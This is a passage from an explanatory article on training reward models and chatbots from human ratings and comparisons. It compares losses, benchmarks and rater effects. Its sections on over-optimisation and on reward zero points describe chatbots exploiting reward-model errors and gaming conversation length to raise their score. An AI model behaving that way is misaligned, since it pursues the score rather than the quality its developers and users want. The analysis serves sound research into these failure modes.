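| Squared error, helpfulness only | 93.0% | Not applicable |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Bradley–Terry with a margin | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Bradley–Terry, multiplied | 92.7% | 93.7% |

The best model trained on ratings and the best one trained only on comparisons differ by 0.3 points. Chance can easily move a score near 93% by half a point on a test of this size, so there is no sign that either format is better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little if the loss uses all the information in the labels. Kreutzer and colleagues' translation experiment favoured ratings, but that experiment used only the direction of each comparison.

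Whether raters score replies separately or compare them directly may still matter. HelpSteer2-Preference reports that in early trials, Bradley–Terry models did relatively poorly when trained on comparisons derived from differences between absolute ratings. One likely reason is that two replies can receive the same rating even when raters would slightly prefer one in a direct comparison.

The two-stage results suggest that ratings and comparisons contain partly different information. The helpfulness model scored 93.0% before it was trained on any comparisons. Further training with the plain or margin loss did not improve the score, but the multiplied loss raised it to 93.7%. The team then used ExPO, which extends the change in the model's weights between the two stages. Extending that change to 1.52 times its original size raised the score to 94.1%. They found this factor by searching in steps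 of 0.01, so some of the last 0.4 points may come from fitting the benchmark.

Raters' written reasons were less useful than their choices. A model trained to write out the raters' reasons before naming the better reply scored 88.1%, while one trained only to name the better reply scored 90.0%.

The model scored 94.1% on RewardBench, ranking first among more than 140 models on 1 October 2024. That ranking is now mostly of historical interest, and even then it depended partly on who chose the correct answers. Skywork's rival model scored 11 to 19 points higher on a few difficult subsets where GPT-4 had chosen the winning replies, but led by no more than about 2 points on similar subsets where people had chosen them.

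The models rank differently on newer benchmarks. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) compares several well-known models on RewardBench and three later tests, PPE-Preference, PPE-Correctness and RMB. The comparison omits the two-stage model but includes Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which Wang and colleagues trained on HelpSteer2 ratings with squared error.

| Model | RewardBench | Average of the three later tests |
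|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 57.8% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.7% | 66.2% |

The three models rank in the opposite order. The paper also leaves RewardBench out of one of its averages because some of the benchmark's material is known to have entered training data. A one-point difference on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence that one loss will produce a better reward model than another.

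### An absolute scale learned from comparisons

The two-stage method needs both ratings and comparisons, but the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, which the same 2026 paper introduces, can learn to give scores from 1 to 9 using only comparisons. It prompts a language model to rate a reply and takes the probability of each digit from 1 to 9 as the next word. The training loss uses the probability that a score drawn for the preferred reply is higher than one drawn for the other.

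Suppose the model gives the preferred reply a 20% chance of a 3, 50% of a 4 and 30% of a 5, and gives the other reply 40%, 40% and 20%. The preferred reply scores higher if it gets a 4 and the other gets a 3, or if it gets a 5 and the other gets a 3 or a 4:

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.44

The loss is −ln 0.44, or 0.82. After training, the reward is the expected score, which is 4.1 for the first reply and 3.8 for the second. Using the most probable digit instead lowered accuracy by 9 to 18 points, mainly because it produced many ties.

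When the researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter model with the plain Bradley–Terry loss, it did 1.1 to 2.1 points worse across their benchmarks. Both versions learned only which reply was preferred, so the difference doesn't depend on labels for how strongly it was preferred.

Comparisons alone don't show how good a reply is. The loss pushes preferred replies towards 9 and the others towards 1, even if both replies are excellent. The researchers therefore added labels of "bad", "normal" and "good", and trained the model to score these replies 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9 respectively. They tested the model on 100 replies that experts had chosen as good and 100 chosen as bad. Its scores mostly fell in the intended ranges.

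These quality labels raised accuracy on PPE-Correctness by 1.1 to 2.1 points but lowered it on RewardBench by 0.2 to 2.4 points. The researchers suspect that the mixed results came from the labels for general prompts, which were produced by coarse AI annotation with simple manual corrections. On role-playing conversations, which had more careful manual labels, the average of four accuracy measures rose from 64.3% to 65.4%, or from 68.1% to 70.2% when the training data also included general comparisons.

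### Testing ordinal regression

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three small language models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 comparisons with preference strengths from −3 to 3. They tested six losses on two benchmarks, RewardBench and RM-Bench. The table gives the averages over the three models.

| Loss | RewardBench, HelpSteer2 | RewardBench, HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench, HelpSteer2 | RM-Bench, HelpSteer3 |
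|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 77.3% | 73.5% | 63.0% | 62.6% |
| Multiplied | 77.9% | 75.6% | 61.9% | 62.1% |
| Soft labels | 74.1% | 73.5% | 58.3% | 61.4% |
| Ordered logit, symmetric thresholds | 79.7% | 77.3% | 64.5% | 63.1% |
| Ordered logit, separate thresholds | 78.4% | 71.8% | 59.0% | 61.2% |
| All-threshold | 79.8% | 70.8% | 62.4% | 58.9% |

The symmetric ordered logit did best overall. It averaged about 2 points more than the margin loss and the multiplied loss, and it came first in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Its results varied widely between models. With Llama trained on HelpSteer2, it beat the best hand-set method on RewardBench by 4.1 points, but with Zephyr trained on the same data, it lost to soft labels by 3.9.

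The version with separate thresholds averaged 3.5 points less than the symmetric version, though the two differ by only three parameters in a model with billions. It seems more likely that random variation and tuning account for much of the difference between methods than that those three parameters matter a great deal. If so, a lead of 2 points is suggestive but not conclusive.

The main results also lack the plain Bradley–Terry loss, so they don't show how much any of the six methods gains from using strength. A separate test with Llama and HelpSteer2 does include it. On RewardBench, the plain model made 433 errors and the symmetric ordered logit made 282. An error count of 282 in 2,985 tasks would mean about 91% accuracy, but the paper reports only 84.3% for the same combination. The 84.3% averages four categories of different sizes, which may explain part of the gap.

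Afsharrad and colleagues emphasise that the ordered logit's errors were also much smaller. When the plain model preferred the wrong reply, its reward was too high by 3.83 on average, compared with 0.50 for the ordered logit. But rewards have no natural unit, and the penalty on the thresholds keeps the ordered logit's rewards small. Dividing all the plain model's rewards by eight would shrink its errors just as much without changing which replies it prefers. To support the claim, the researchers would have to compare the errors with the spread of each model's rewards.

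The symmetric model also learned, to some extent, to predict how strong a preference was. On 448 test pairs it predicted the exact level of preference 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. For comparison, the researchers fitted thresholds to models already trained on the hand-set losses, and the best of these came within one level 48.7% of the time. This is a weak baseline, because about 22% of pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference as a whole average out to a tie and 33% to a slight preference, so always predicting a tie would come within one level about 55% of the time.

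Learned thresholds may help most when labels have a consistent bias. Even when the researchers shifted every label by one level, the RewardBench score hardly changed. Thresholds can move to make up for such a shift. This could help a team whose vendor trains raters to say "better" where others would say "slightly better". But a team that combines data from two vendors with different habits would need separate thresholds for each, because one set can't fit both.

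### Comparing strength only within one rater

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing the strength of preferences only within groups where it should mean the same thing. In MultiPref, for example, each group can contain one rater's answers. If a rater clearly prefers one reply in the first pair and slightly prefers one in the second, the model learns to give the first pair a larger gap in rewards. The method doesn't assume how much larger the gap should be, or that other raters mean the same thing by "clearly".

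For two such pairs, write s for the reward gap in the pair with the clear preference and w for the gap in the other:

loss = −ln(e^s / (e^s + e^w + 1)) − ln(e^w / (e^w + 1))

The second part is the plain Bradley–Terry loss for the weaker preference. The first part is low only when s is positive and larger than w. The loss is 0.72 when the gaps are s = 2 and w = 1, and 1.53 when they are swapped, while the plain loss is 0.44 in both cases. A group with only one pair gives the plain loss, so the method can also use pairs without information about strength.

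Kaufmann and colleagues tested several measures of preference strength on MultiPref, whose raters marked preferences as slight or clear. They repeated each test 30 times with different splits of the data. Using the raters' stated strength improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 points over the plain loss, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). Response times did not help, perhaps because raters also had to answer other questions. Ranking pairs by how much the four raters agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points, and the model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the plain loss.

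### How much strength labels add

Only a few experiments use the same data to compare a loss that uses preference strength with one that ignores it. The role-playing tests in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* are among them, because the paper's "margin" baseline actually weights the loss by preference strength.

| Source and training data | Use of strength | Test | Gain over the plain loss |
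|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2-Preference | Margin | RewardBench | 0.0 points |
| Same | Multiplied loss | RewardBench | 1.2 points |
| Wang and colleagues, starting from the helpfulness model | Margin | RewardBench | 0.3 points |
| Same | Multiplied loss | RewardBench | 1.0 point |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, role-play | Multiplied loss | Role-play | 0.7 points |
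| Same, with general comparisons added | Multiplied loss | Role-play | 1.6 points |
| Kaufmann and colleagues, MultiPref | Ranking within each rater | RewardBench 2 | 0.6 points |

None of the gains is negative, so strength probably helps across datasets, but usually by less than 2 points. The multiplied loss has the better record in direct comparisons with the plain loss. For Llama 2, Meta found that a margin could improve accuracy on helpfulness, especially when the replies clearly differed. According to Lambert, Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank after the team scaled up.

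The gains may also not carry over to the chatbot. Wang and colleagues used the three comparison losses to train chatbots directly with DPO. The chatbots scored 52.8% on Arena-Hard with the plain loss, 52.6% with the margin loss and 52.9% with the multiplied loss, each plus or minus about 3 points.

Some of the apparent benefit of using preference strength may come from agreement among raters. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the strength of a preference is the average of three raters' answers. A pair gets the top strength only if at least two of them said "much better" and the third said at least "better". Multiplying the loss by this average therefore gives more weight to pairs on which raters agreed, and agreement was the signal that worked best on MultiPref. A test that weighted unanimous and divided pairs differently, while ignoring stated strength, would help separate the two effects. If most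 of the benefit comes from agreement, a project that already pays several people to judge each pair could get most of it by asking only which reply is better.

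## Training the chatbot against the learned reward

Once the reward model can score any reply, reinforcement learning uses its scores to train the chatbot. The method is simple enough to work through by hand, and doing so shows which features of a rating affect the chatbot and which cancel out.

### One update

As in the jumper example, each update makes replies that score above the average more likely and the rest less likely. The average serves as a baseline in the policy-gradient formula, which gives the direction of the adjustment:

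adjustment = average of (reward − baseline) × ∇ ln π(reply | prompt)

Here π(reply | prompt) is the probability the policy gives the reply, and ∇ ln π is the direction of change in the settings that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. The jumper replies had rewards of 3.5 for hot water, 4.2 for cold water and 2.4 for the dry cleaner. Suppose a toy policy has one setting per reply and starts by giving each reply a probability of one third. A single large step raises the cold-water reply to 43% and the hot-water reply to 34%, and lowers the dry-cleaner reply to 23%. The average reward rises from 3.37 to 3.54, which is above the hot-water reply's 3.5, so the next update will make that reply less likely.

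In a real reply, the same number multiplies the adjustment for every word, so the sensible advice to blot the stain gets as much credit or blame as the advice to use hot water. Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, trained a second network, called a critic, to predict the final score from the words written so far, and used its prediction as a separate baseline for each word. Simpler methods use a running average of past rewards as the baseline, or the average reward for a group of replies to the same prompt.

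### Staying close to the starting model

With the usual penalty for drifting away from the original chatbot, the policy tries to maximise the average of:

reward − β × ln(π(reply | prompt) / π₀(reply | prompt))

In this formula, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. A reply that has become twice as likely as at the start loses 0.69 × β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's replies is called the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

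If training reached the best possible policy, each reply's probability would be proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward / β). For the jumper replies, this gives:

| β | Hot water | Cold water | Dry cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 47% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 19% | 78% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0% |

With a weak penalty, the policy gives almost the same answer every time. This is fine if the reward model is right to favor that answer, but if it is wrong, the policy produces few other replies from which it could learn a better one.

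### Comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) comes from rearranging the formula for the best policy. If the probabilities depend on the rewards, one can also work out the rewards from the probabilities:

reward = β × ln(π(reply | prompt) / π₀(reply | prompt)) + a constant for the prompt

The constant is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels out of the difference between two replies' rewards. Developers can therefore put this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss, −ln σ(d), and train the chatbot directly on the raters' comparisons, using the chatbot's own probabilities in place of the reward model.

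Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred reply and halved that of the rejected one. The difference in implied reward, d, is 0.1 × (ln 2 − ln 0.5), or 0.14, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. The loss depends only on d, so DPO can also reduce it by making both replies less likely, provided that the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor.

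Developers can add the strength of a preference to this loss in the same ways as in a reward model. With a soft label of 0.95, training again stops widening the gap when d reaches 2.94. Since d is β times the difference in log-probability ratios, that difference would have to reach 29.4 when β is 0.1, or about 0.15 per word across two 100-word replies. In the HelpSteer2-Preference experiments, however, using the strength of preferences made almost no difference to chatbots trained with DPO.

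DPO cannot use a single absolute rating. Developers first have to pair up replies and treat the higher-rated one as preferred, which discards how good either reply was.

### When the numbers on the labels matter

When the chatbot is trained on single replies, numbering the five labels from −2 to 2 instead of 1 to 5 has no effect. The change subtracts 3 from every reward and from the average reward, so the difference between each reward and the average stays the same.

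The choice matters when a policy can affect how long a conversation lasts, because the shift is added at every turn. The table compares the total reward for ten "poor" turns with the total for four "excellent" ones.

| Conversation | Discount factor | Labels from 1 to 5 | Labels from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten "poor" turns | None | 20 | −10 |
| Four "excellent" turns | None | 20 | 8 |
| Ten "poor" turns | 0.5 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
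| Four "excellent" turns | 0.5 | 9.4 | 3.8 |

With labels from 1 to 5 and no discounting, a chatbot can make up for bad replies by keeping the user talking, since even a "very poor" reply adds a point. With labels from −2 to 2, a bad reply lowers the total, but a chatbot whose remaining replies are likely to be bad can get a higher total by ending the conversation early. The zero point determines which replies count as worse than no reply, and raters who choose between "poor" and "acceptable" have not been asked to judge that. MILABOT's designers put zero at "acceptable", and their discount factor of at most 0.5 would have limited the damage from a worse choice.

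The zero point can also matter for single replies if the developers train on a fixed log of replies without subtracting a baseline. In their overview of learning from such logs, Kreutzer and colleagues explain that if ratings are mapped to values from 0 to 1, replies with a value of 0 have no effect, and training makes every other reply in the log more likely, including the bad ones. When the policy generates its own replies, making one more likely takes probability away from the others in the sample, so the effects of adding a constant to every reward cancel out over many samples. They don't cancel out with a fixed log. Subtracting the average reward solves the problem, because below-average replies then have negative values.

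Rescaling the rewards, unlike shifting them, changes the effect of β. Mapping 1 to 5 onto 0 to 1 divides every gap between rewards by four, so the same β becomes four times as strong. In the earlier table, a β of 0.5 would then give the cold-water reply 47% instead of 78%. Developers can compensate by lowering β.

Training can't easily compensate for uneven steps between rewards, which can change the kind of reply it favours. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, asked people whether they agreed that a reply was, for example, helpful, and gave the five answers rewards of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Suppose one kind of reply always gets "agree", and another gets "neutral" half the time and "strongly agree" the other half. With equal steps from 0 to 1, both average 0.75. With the paper's rewards, the first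 averages 0.8 and the second still 0.75, so training would favour the first. The paper doesn't explain the choice of values.

### What noise does to training

Random errors in a reward mostly slow learning down. If a rater's errors average zero for every reply, they make individual policy-gradient adjustments more erratic but leave the expected adjustment unchanged. A systematic error, such as a habit of overrating confident replies, changes the expected adjustment, so training reinforces confidence as if it were quality.

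Suppose the cold-water reply deserves an average score of 4.2 and the hot-water reply deserves 3.5, and each rating has a random error, typically of 1 point. The table shows the chance that the hot-water reply gets the higher average rating.

| Ratings of each reply | Random error only | Raters also overrate hot water by 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 58% |
| 20 | 1% | 83% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 98% |

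Nguyen and colleagues tested how much random error in its feedback a system can tolerate. They took programs that translated German or Chinese into English and trained them further on about 165,000 sentences per language. The program produced one translation of each sentence and received one sentence-level BLEU score, which the researchers distorted to imitate three habits of human raters. They measured progress with the undistorted scores. When the training scores were also undistorted, training raised the average by 2.8 points out of 100 for German and 1.1 for Chinese.

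| Distortion | How they simulated it | Effect on the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse scales | Rounded scores to between 2 and 11 levels | None with six or more levels, then a steady decline |
| Random variation | Added noise based on how crowdworkers' ratings of 7,200 translations varied | About 30% smaller at the human level of noise |
| Harshness or generosity | Bent the whole scale down or up | Under 10% smaller in most cases, up to 35% with extreme harshness |

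Random variation did the most harm. With as much variation as human ratings show, a translation with a true score of 50 could easily receive anything from 20 to 80, yet the programs kept about 70% of their gain. Even scores with only two levels produced an improvement of at least a point. Using six levels did no measurable harm, and a five-point scale has only one fewer. But most BLEU scores were low and many of the upper levels were nearly empty, so the result doesn't directly show how many points a scale for human raters needs.

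Harshness did little damage because it kept translations in the same order and every simulated rater was equally harsh. Extreme harshness did hurt, because it squeezed most scores towards zero and left little difference between a bad translation and a fair one. The results are reassuring about noisy raters, but the experiment did not include raters with a shared bias towards the wrong thing, such as fluent translations that change the meaning.

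The experiment also gave the program a fresh score for every new translation, so errors could average out. A reward model instead learns from a fixed set of ratings. If two careless ratings of 5 lead it to associate a certain phrase with quality, it will reward that phrase every time, and the raters' random error becomes a systematic error for the policy. Collecting more ratings makes this less likely, but running the reinforcement learning for longer does not.

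### The shop ratings

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) describes the failed eBay project that preceded the experiment with student raters. Shoppers could give the Spanish translation of an English product title one to five stars, and the team had 148,000 ratings covering 69,412 titles.

The researchers had three bilingual experts rate 1,000 of the titles again. The experts' average scores did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). One title, for a packet of mixed bean seeds, averaged 4.66 from the experts and 1.0 from shoppers. When three other experts reviewed 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings, they agreed with only 42% of them, and mostly with the high ones. The researchers suggest that shoppers may have been rating the photograph, the product or their experience of the sale. Half of the titles also had five stars,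 so there were few differences to learn from in training.

The team concluded that the ratings were unreliable. The evidence suggests a worse problem, that many of them measured something other than translation, but it isn't conclusive. The experts also disagreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.12, and the noise in their scores would have partly hidden any real correlation with the ratings. The kappa was unweighted, so it overstates their disagreement. A reward model trained on the ratings predicted them poorly, with a correlation of 0.12, compared with 0.88 for one trained on BLEU scores.

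Shoppers' searches and clicks were more useful than their ratings. Shoppers had a reason to click on a title they understood, but no particular reason to rate one carefully. The team collected 164,065 cases of someone searching in Spanish and clicking on a translated title, then rewarded translations that used words from the search. This improved both the match with shoppers' searches and the BLEU score.

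The later experiment with 800 student-rated translations did succeed. It also gives a rough idea of how much the students' errors worsened the results, because Kreutzer and colleagues trained the same translation system with several kinds of reward.

| Reward | BLEU score |
|---|---|
| None (starting system) | 27.0 |
| The students' ratings of 800 translations, used directly | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on the students' ratings | 28.1 |
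| Reward model trained on a program's scores for the same translations | 28.2 |
| A program's score for every new translation | 32.5 |

Replacing the students' ratings with a program's scores added only 0.1 points. Having the program score every new translation added another 4.3. Some of that gap arose because the program's score resembles BLEU, the measure used for the test, but most of the remaining problem was apparently that a reward model trained on so few rated translations could not score new ones accurately. The researchers also made the system choose mostly high-probability translations during training, to avoid those the reward model could not score reliably.

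### Too much of a good reward

A reward model's score for a reply is the reply's quality plus some error, so training a chatbot to get high scores favours replies with large positive errors. Suppose 1,000 replies all deserve a 3.5 and the reward model's errors are typically 0.5 points. The highest-scoring reply will get about 5.1, although it is no better than the rest, and training will make replies like it more common. As training continues, the reward increasingly reflects the reward model's errors, a problem called over-optimisation.

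The best-known measurements are from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and had it label pairs of replies. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, and policies against the smaller models. As a policy moved away from its starting point, the smaller model's scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose, levelled off and fell. In reinforcement learning, the large model's scores roughly followed this curve:

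gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when ln d equals a / b − 1, and further training then makes replies worse. Larger reward models did better. The KL penalty did not improve the quality reached at a given d, so in these experiments it had much the same effect as stopping training early.

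Later work found the same over-optimisation in more realistic conditions, along with a partial remedy. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and gave the policy a cautious reward, for example the lowest of their scores, which makes it harder to exploit one model's mistake. This reduced over-optimisation both with the original labels and when a quarter of them were made wrong. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that models trained with methods of this kind also get worse as they move away from the starting model, sometimes before the first pass through the training data is complete.

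Experiments that use a stand-in for human raters can't show what happens when raters share a mistake, because they treat the stand-in's ratings as correct by definition. Neither a cautious ensemble of reward models nor a KL penalty tuned to the raters' approval would correct such a mistake.

### Comparing rating designs in trained chatbots

Few studies test how the design of a rating task affects the chatbot trained on the ratings. Ali and colleagues did so with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Each participant rated five replies to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The replies came from a chatbot without safety training, and some were vile. About three people rated each of the 1,761 replies, and they disagreed on 85% of them.

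The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized chatbots, also without safety training, on different versions of the ratings. They varied the scale, the treatment of disagreement, the group of raters and the training method. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the toxicity of the chatbots' responses from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in toxicity after this training.

| Version of the ratings | Method | Change in toxicity |
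|---|---|---|
| Five points, every rating kept | DPO | −0.242 |
| Three points, every rating kept | DPO | −0.225 |
| Two points, neutral ratings dropped | DPO | −0.198 |
| Five points, ratings averaged | DPO | −0.229 |
| Five points, most common rating | DPO | −0.158 |
| Five points, first rater only | DPO | −0.146 |
| Five points, unanimous replies only | DPO | −0.039 |
| Toxicity and emotional awareness together | DPO | −0.159 |
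| Toxicity and emotional awareness together | GRPO | −0.020 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that a five-point scale works 22% better than a two-point scale. The direction is plausible, but every participant used the five-point scale, and the researchers merged answers afterwards to make the shorter ones. DPO uses only which of two replies has the higher rating, so a finer scale can help only by changing which replies can be paired, for instance by separating "agree" from "strongly agree". The two-point version also lost all its neutral ratings. The five-point scale's advantage may therefore come from having more training pairs. The difference between five and three points is small, but its reported p-value (0.0140) is almost identical to the one for the much larger difference between five and two points (0.0141), so one of them may be a mistake.

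Their second conclusion is that preserving disagreement works 53% better than majority voting. But averaging removes disagreement too, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating. Majority voting may have done badly because three raters with five possible answers often all choose differently, and the researchers then picked a rating at random. That would explain why voting barely beat using the first rater alone. The unanimous version had too little data, since only about 260 of the replies would have qualified.

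The comparison of training methods is even harder to interpret. In GRPO, or Group Relative Policy Optimization, the chatbot writes several replies to each prompt. The method then subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. Every new reply therefore needs a reward, but the paper gives only the values for the five labels and doesn't explain how unrated replies were assigned one. If the rewards did not differ between the new replies, GRPO had nothing to learn from, and its weak result would not be evidence against reinforcement learning in general.

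Ratings from different groups also produced slightly different chatbots. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by a further 0.035. Emotional awareness rose by 0.049 when training used liberals' ratings instead of conservatives', and by 0.046 when it used White participants' ratings instead of Black participants'. The groups had judged the same replies differently. For example, the paper reports that men rated replies 18% less toxic, but this figure is a difference in the odds of a higher rating, not in the ratings themselves.

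All of these comparisons depend on GPT-4o-mini's scores for toxicity and emotional awareness. Two experts checked 50 replies, and the average agreement was 85%, but with so few replies the true rate could easily be 75% or 95%. The paper doesn't specify how close two toxicity scores had to be to count as agreeing. More importantly, none of the participants rated the trained chatbots. When training on one group's ratings gives a higher score, the chatbot has moved closer to GPT-4o-mini's standard, but not necessarily closer to what that group wanted.

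The researchers also didn't measure whether the trained chatbots were still helpful, although participants had rated helpfulness. A chatbot that answered every prompt with "I'd rather not discuss that" would score close to zero for toxicity. Much of the change also seems to have been general, since training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as the 0.083 from training on emotional awareness itself. The starting chatbots were so rude that training them towards nearly any better-rated reply may have improved both scores. The same choice of scale might matter much less for a chatbot that is already polite.

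## Labels that reflect particular raters or groups

Ali and colleagues found that training on different groups' ratings produced slightly different chatbots. A single rater who supplies enough of the labels can have a similar effect.

### How one person's habits reach the chatbot

Suppose one rater adds a point to any reply with a bulleted list and supplies 40% of a project's labels. The other raters don't care about bullets. If the project assigns replies at random and trains its reward model with squared error, the model learns the average label, so bulleted replies get a bonus:

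0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 points

Reinforcement learning can turn this apparent compromise between the raters into a chatbot that formats nearly every reply to one person's taste. If the original chatbot used bullets in 20% of its replies, and the replies are otherwise equally good, the best possible policy uses bullets in 36% of replies with a drift penalty β of 0.5 and in 93% with a β of 0.1.

Harshness usually does less harm. If the same rater were also a point harsher than everyone else, the reward model would lower every score by about 0.4, and the chatbot's training would remove this shift by subtracting the average reward. Harshness matters if the replies this rater scores differ from those other people score. For example, if a harsh rater scores most of the replies from one chatbot, the reward model may learn to score that chatbot's style lower.

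Raters who use the ends of the scale have more influence than those who stay in the middle. Suppose two raters supply equal numbers of labels. The first gives bulleted replies a 5 and plain ones a 1, while the second gives bulleted replies a 3 and plain ones a 4. Bulleted replies average 4 and plain ones 2.5, although the raters are evenly split. Standardising each rater's scores would remove this advantage, but not the first rater's preference for bullets.

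Some raters also let one impression affect every score, which psychologists call the halo effect. If a rater likes a reply's friendly tone and adds a point each for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, the reward rises by 0.65 + 0.8 + 0.45 = 1.9 points under HelpSteer2's weights. The chatbot is then partly rewarded for friendliness through scores that the developers meant to reward accuracy.

### When a few people supply most of the labels

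One person supplying 40% of the labels is an extreme case, but a small group often supplies most of them. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the early data for Anthropic's 2022 assistant.

If those 20 people contributed equally, each supplied 4% of the labels, and one person who added a point for bullets would raise the average by only 0.04 points. But the tastes of 20 people don't cancel out as well as those of several hundred. A standard measure of this is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each person's share of the labels. Here that gives 1 / (20 × 0.04²), or about 31, even if the remaining 20% of the data came from a very large crowd. The data are therefore about as representative as labels from 31 equally active people, or fewer if the 20 contributed unequally. If three in ten people in the wider pool would add a point for bullets, the bonus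 learned from 31 people would typically fall between 0.22 and 0.38. Collecting more labels from the same people would not narrow that range.

A model may also learn to recognise prolific workers. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three sets of language questions that crowdworkers wrote. OpenBookQA tests science knowledge, CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and MNLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained the same language model, BERT, in several ways.

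| | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of examples from the five most active workers | 53% | 70% | 22% |
| Accuracy without the worker's identity | 52.2% | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| Accuracy with the worker's identity | 56.4% | 55.3% | 84.5% |
| Change in accuracy on five groups of unseen workers | −12 to −23 points | −10 to +7 points | −5 to +3 points |

The model answered questions better when it was told who wrote them, though the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance. It could also often identify the most active CommonsenseQA workers from their writing alone. On OpenBookQA, it did much worse on questions from workers it had not seen in training. This drop was large for all five groups of workers tested, but its exact size is uncertain because each group had written only about 40 to 130 questions.

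Accuracy might have dropped on unseen workers' questions only because those questions were harder. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out one prolific worker at a time, then moved 10 to 30% of that worker's questions into the training set. Accuracy on the worker's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points for OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that the model had needed to learn the worker's habits. Accuracy barely changed for MNLI, so the drops there probably came from harder questions.

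Chatbot raters usually judge text that someone else wrote, so the data reveals less about them. But Anthropic's raters also wrote the messages to the chatbot. A reward model trained on their choices could learn to associate a style of question with the preferences of the raters who write that way, and then use those preferences to score replies to any user with a similar style.

### Testing on new raters

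Developers usually test a reward model on a random sample of labels that they kept out of training. The same people supplied both sets, so a model that has learned one rater's liking for bullets gets credit for it. A better test keeps out people as well as labels:

1. Choose some raters at random and leave all their labels out of training.
2. Have these raters and some of the training raters score the same new replies, so that both groups face equally difficult ones.
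3. Compare the reward model's errors for the two groups.

The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. In the bullet example, new raters who don't care about bullets will score bulleted replies 0.4 points below the model's prediction on average. The original raters' errors average zero, because one person scores those replies 0.6 points above the prediction and the others score them 0.4 below. Yet the average squared error from bullets is 0.24 for the original raters and only 0.16 for the new ones, so a developer who looked only at squared error would conclude that the model worked better for the new raters.

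Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models for InstructGPT could predict the preferences of raters they were not trained on. They divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of preferences from raters in the training groups and 69.6% from raters in the group left out. The small drop is reassuring, but the same company had recruited all the raters, so the result is weak evidence about how well the models would predict the preferences of people it would not have hired.

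Outsiders can repeat the test only if a dataset identifies its raters, at least by a code. MultiPref's public data do this, but HelpSteer2's do not. Two other datasets also link rater codes to demographic details. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains scores from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, and *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains safety judgements of conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot.

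| Dataset | Kind of label | Raters | Ratings of each item |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Five-point graded comparison | 227 | 4 |
| PRISM | Absolute rating on a slider, stored as 1 to 100 | 1,500 | Usually 1 |
| DICES, 990 conversations | Safe, unsafe or unsure | 173 | 60 to 70 |
| DICES, 350 conversations | Safe, unsafe or unsure | 123 | 123 |

None of these datasets has absolute ratings on a five-point scale. The smaller DICES set is the best for comparing raters, because everyone judged the same conversations. PRISM has many more people, and no one person supplied a large share of the scores, since participants gave fewer than 50 each on average. But they wrote their own prompts, so a difference between two people's scores may come from what they asked about.

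### How much do demographic groups explain?

For PRISM, researchers recruited participants through Prolific to talk to 21 language models. Participants saw up to four replies to their opening message and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", without seeing the numerical score. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what makes a good reply, and encouraged them to bring up their values and controversial subjects.

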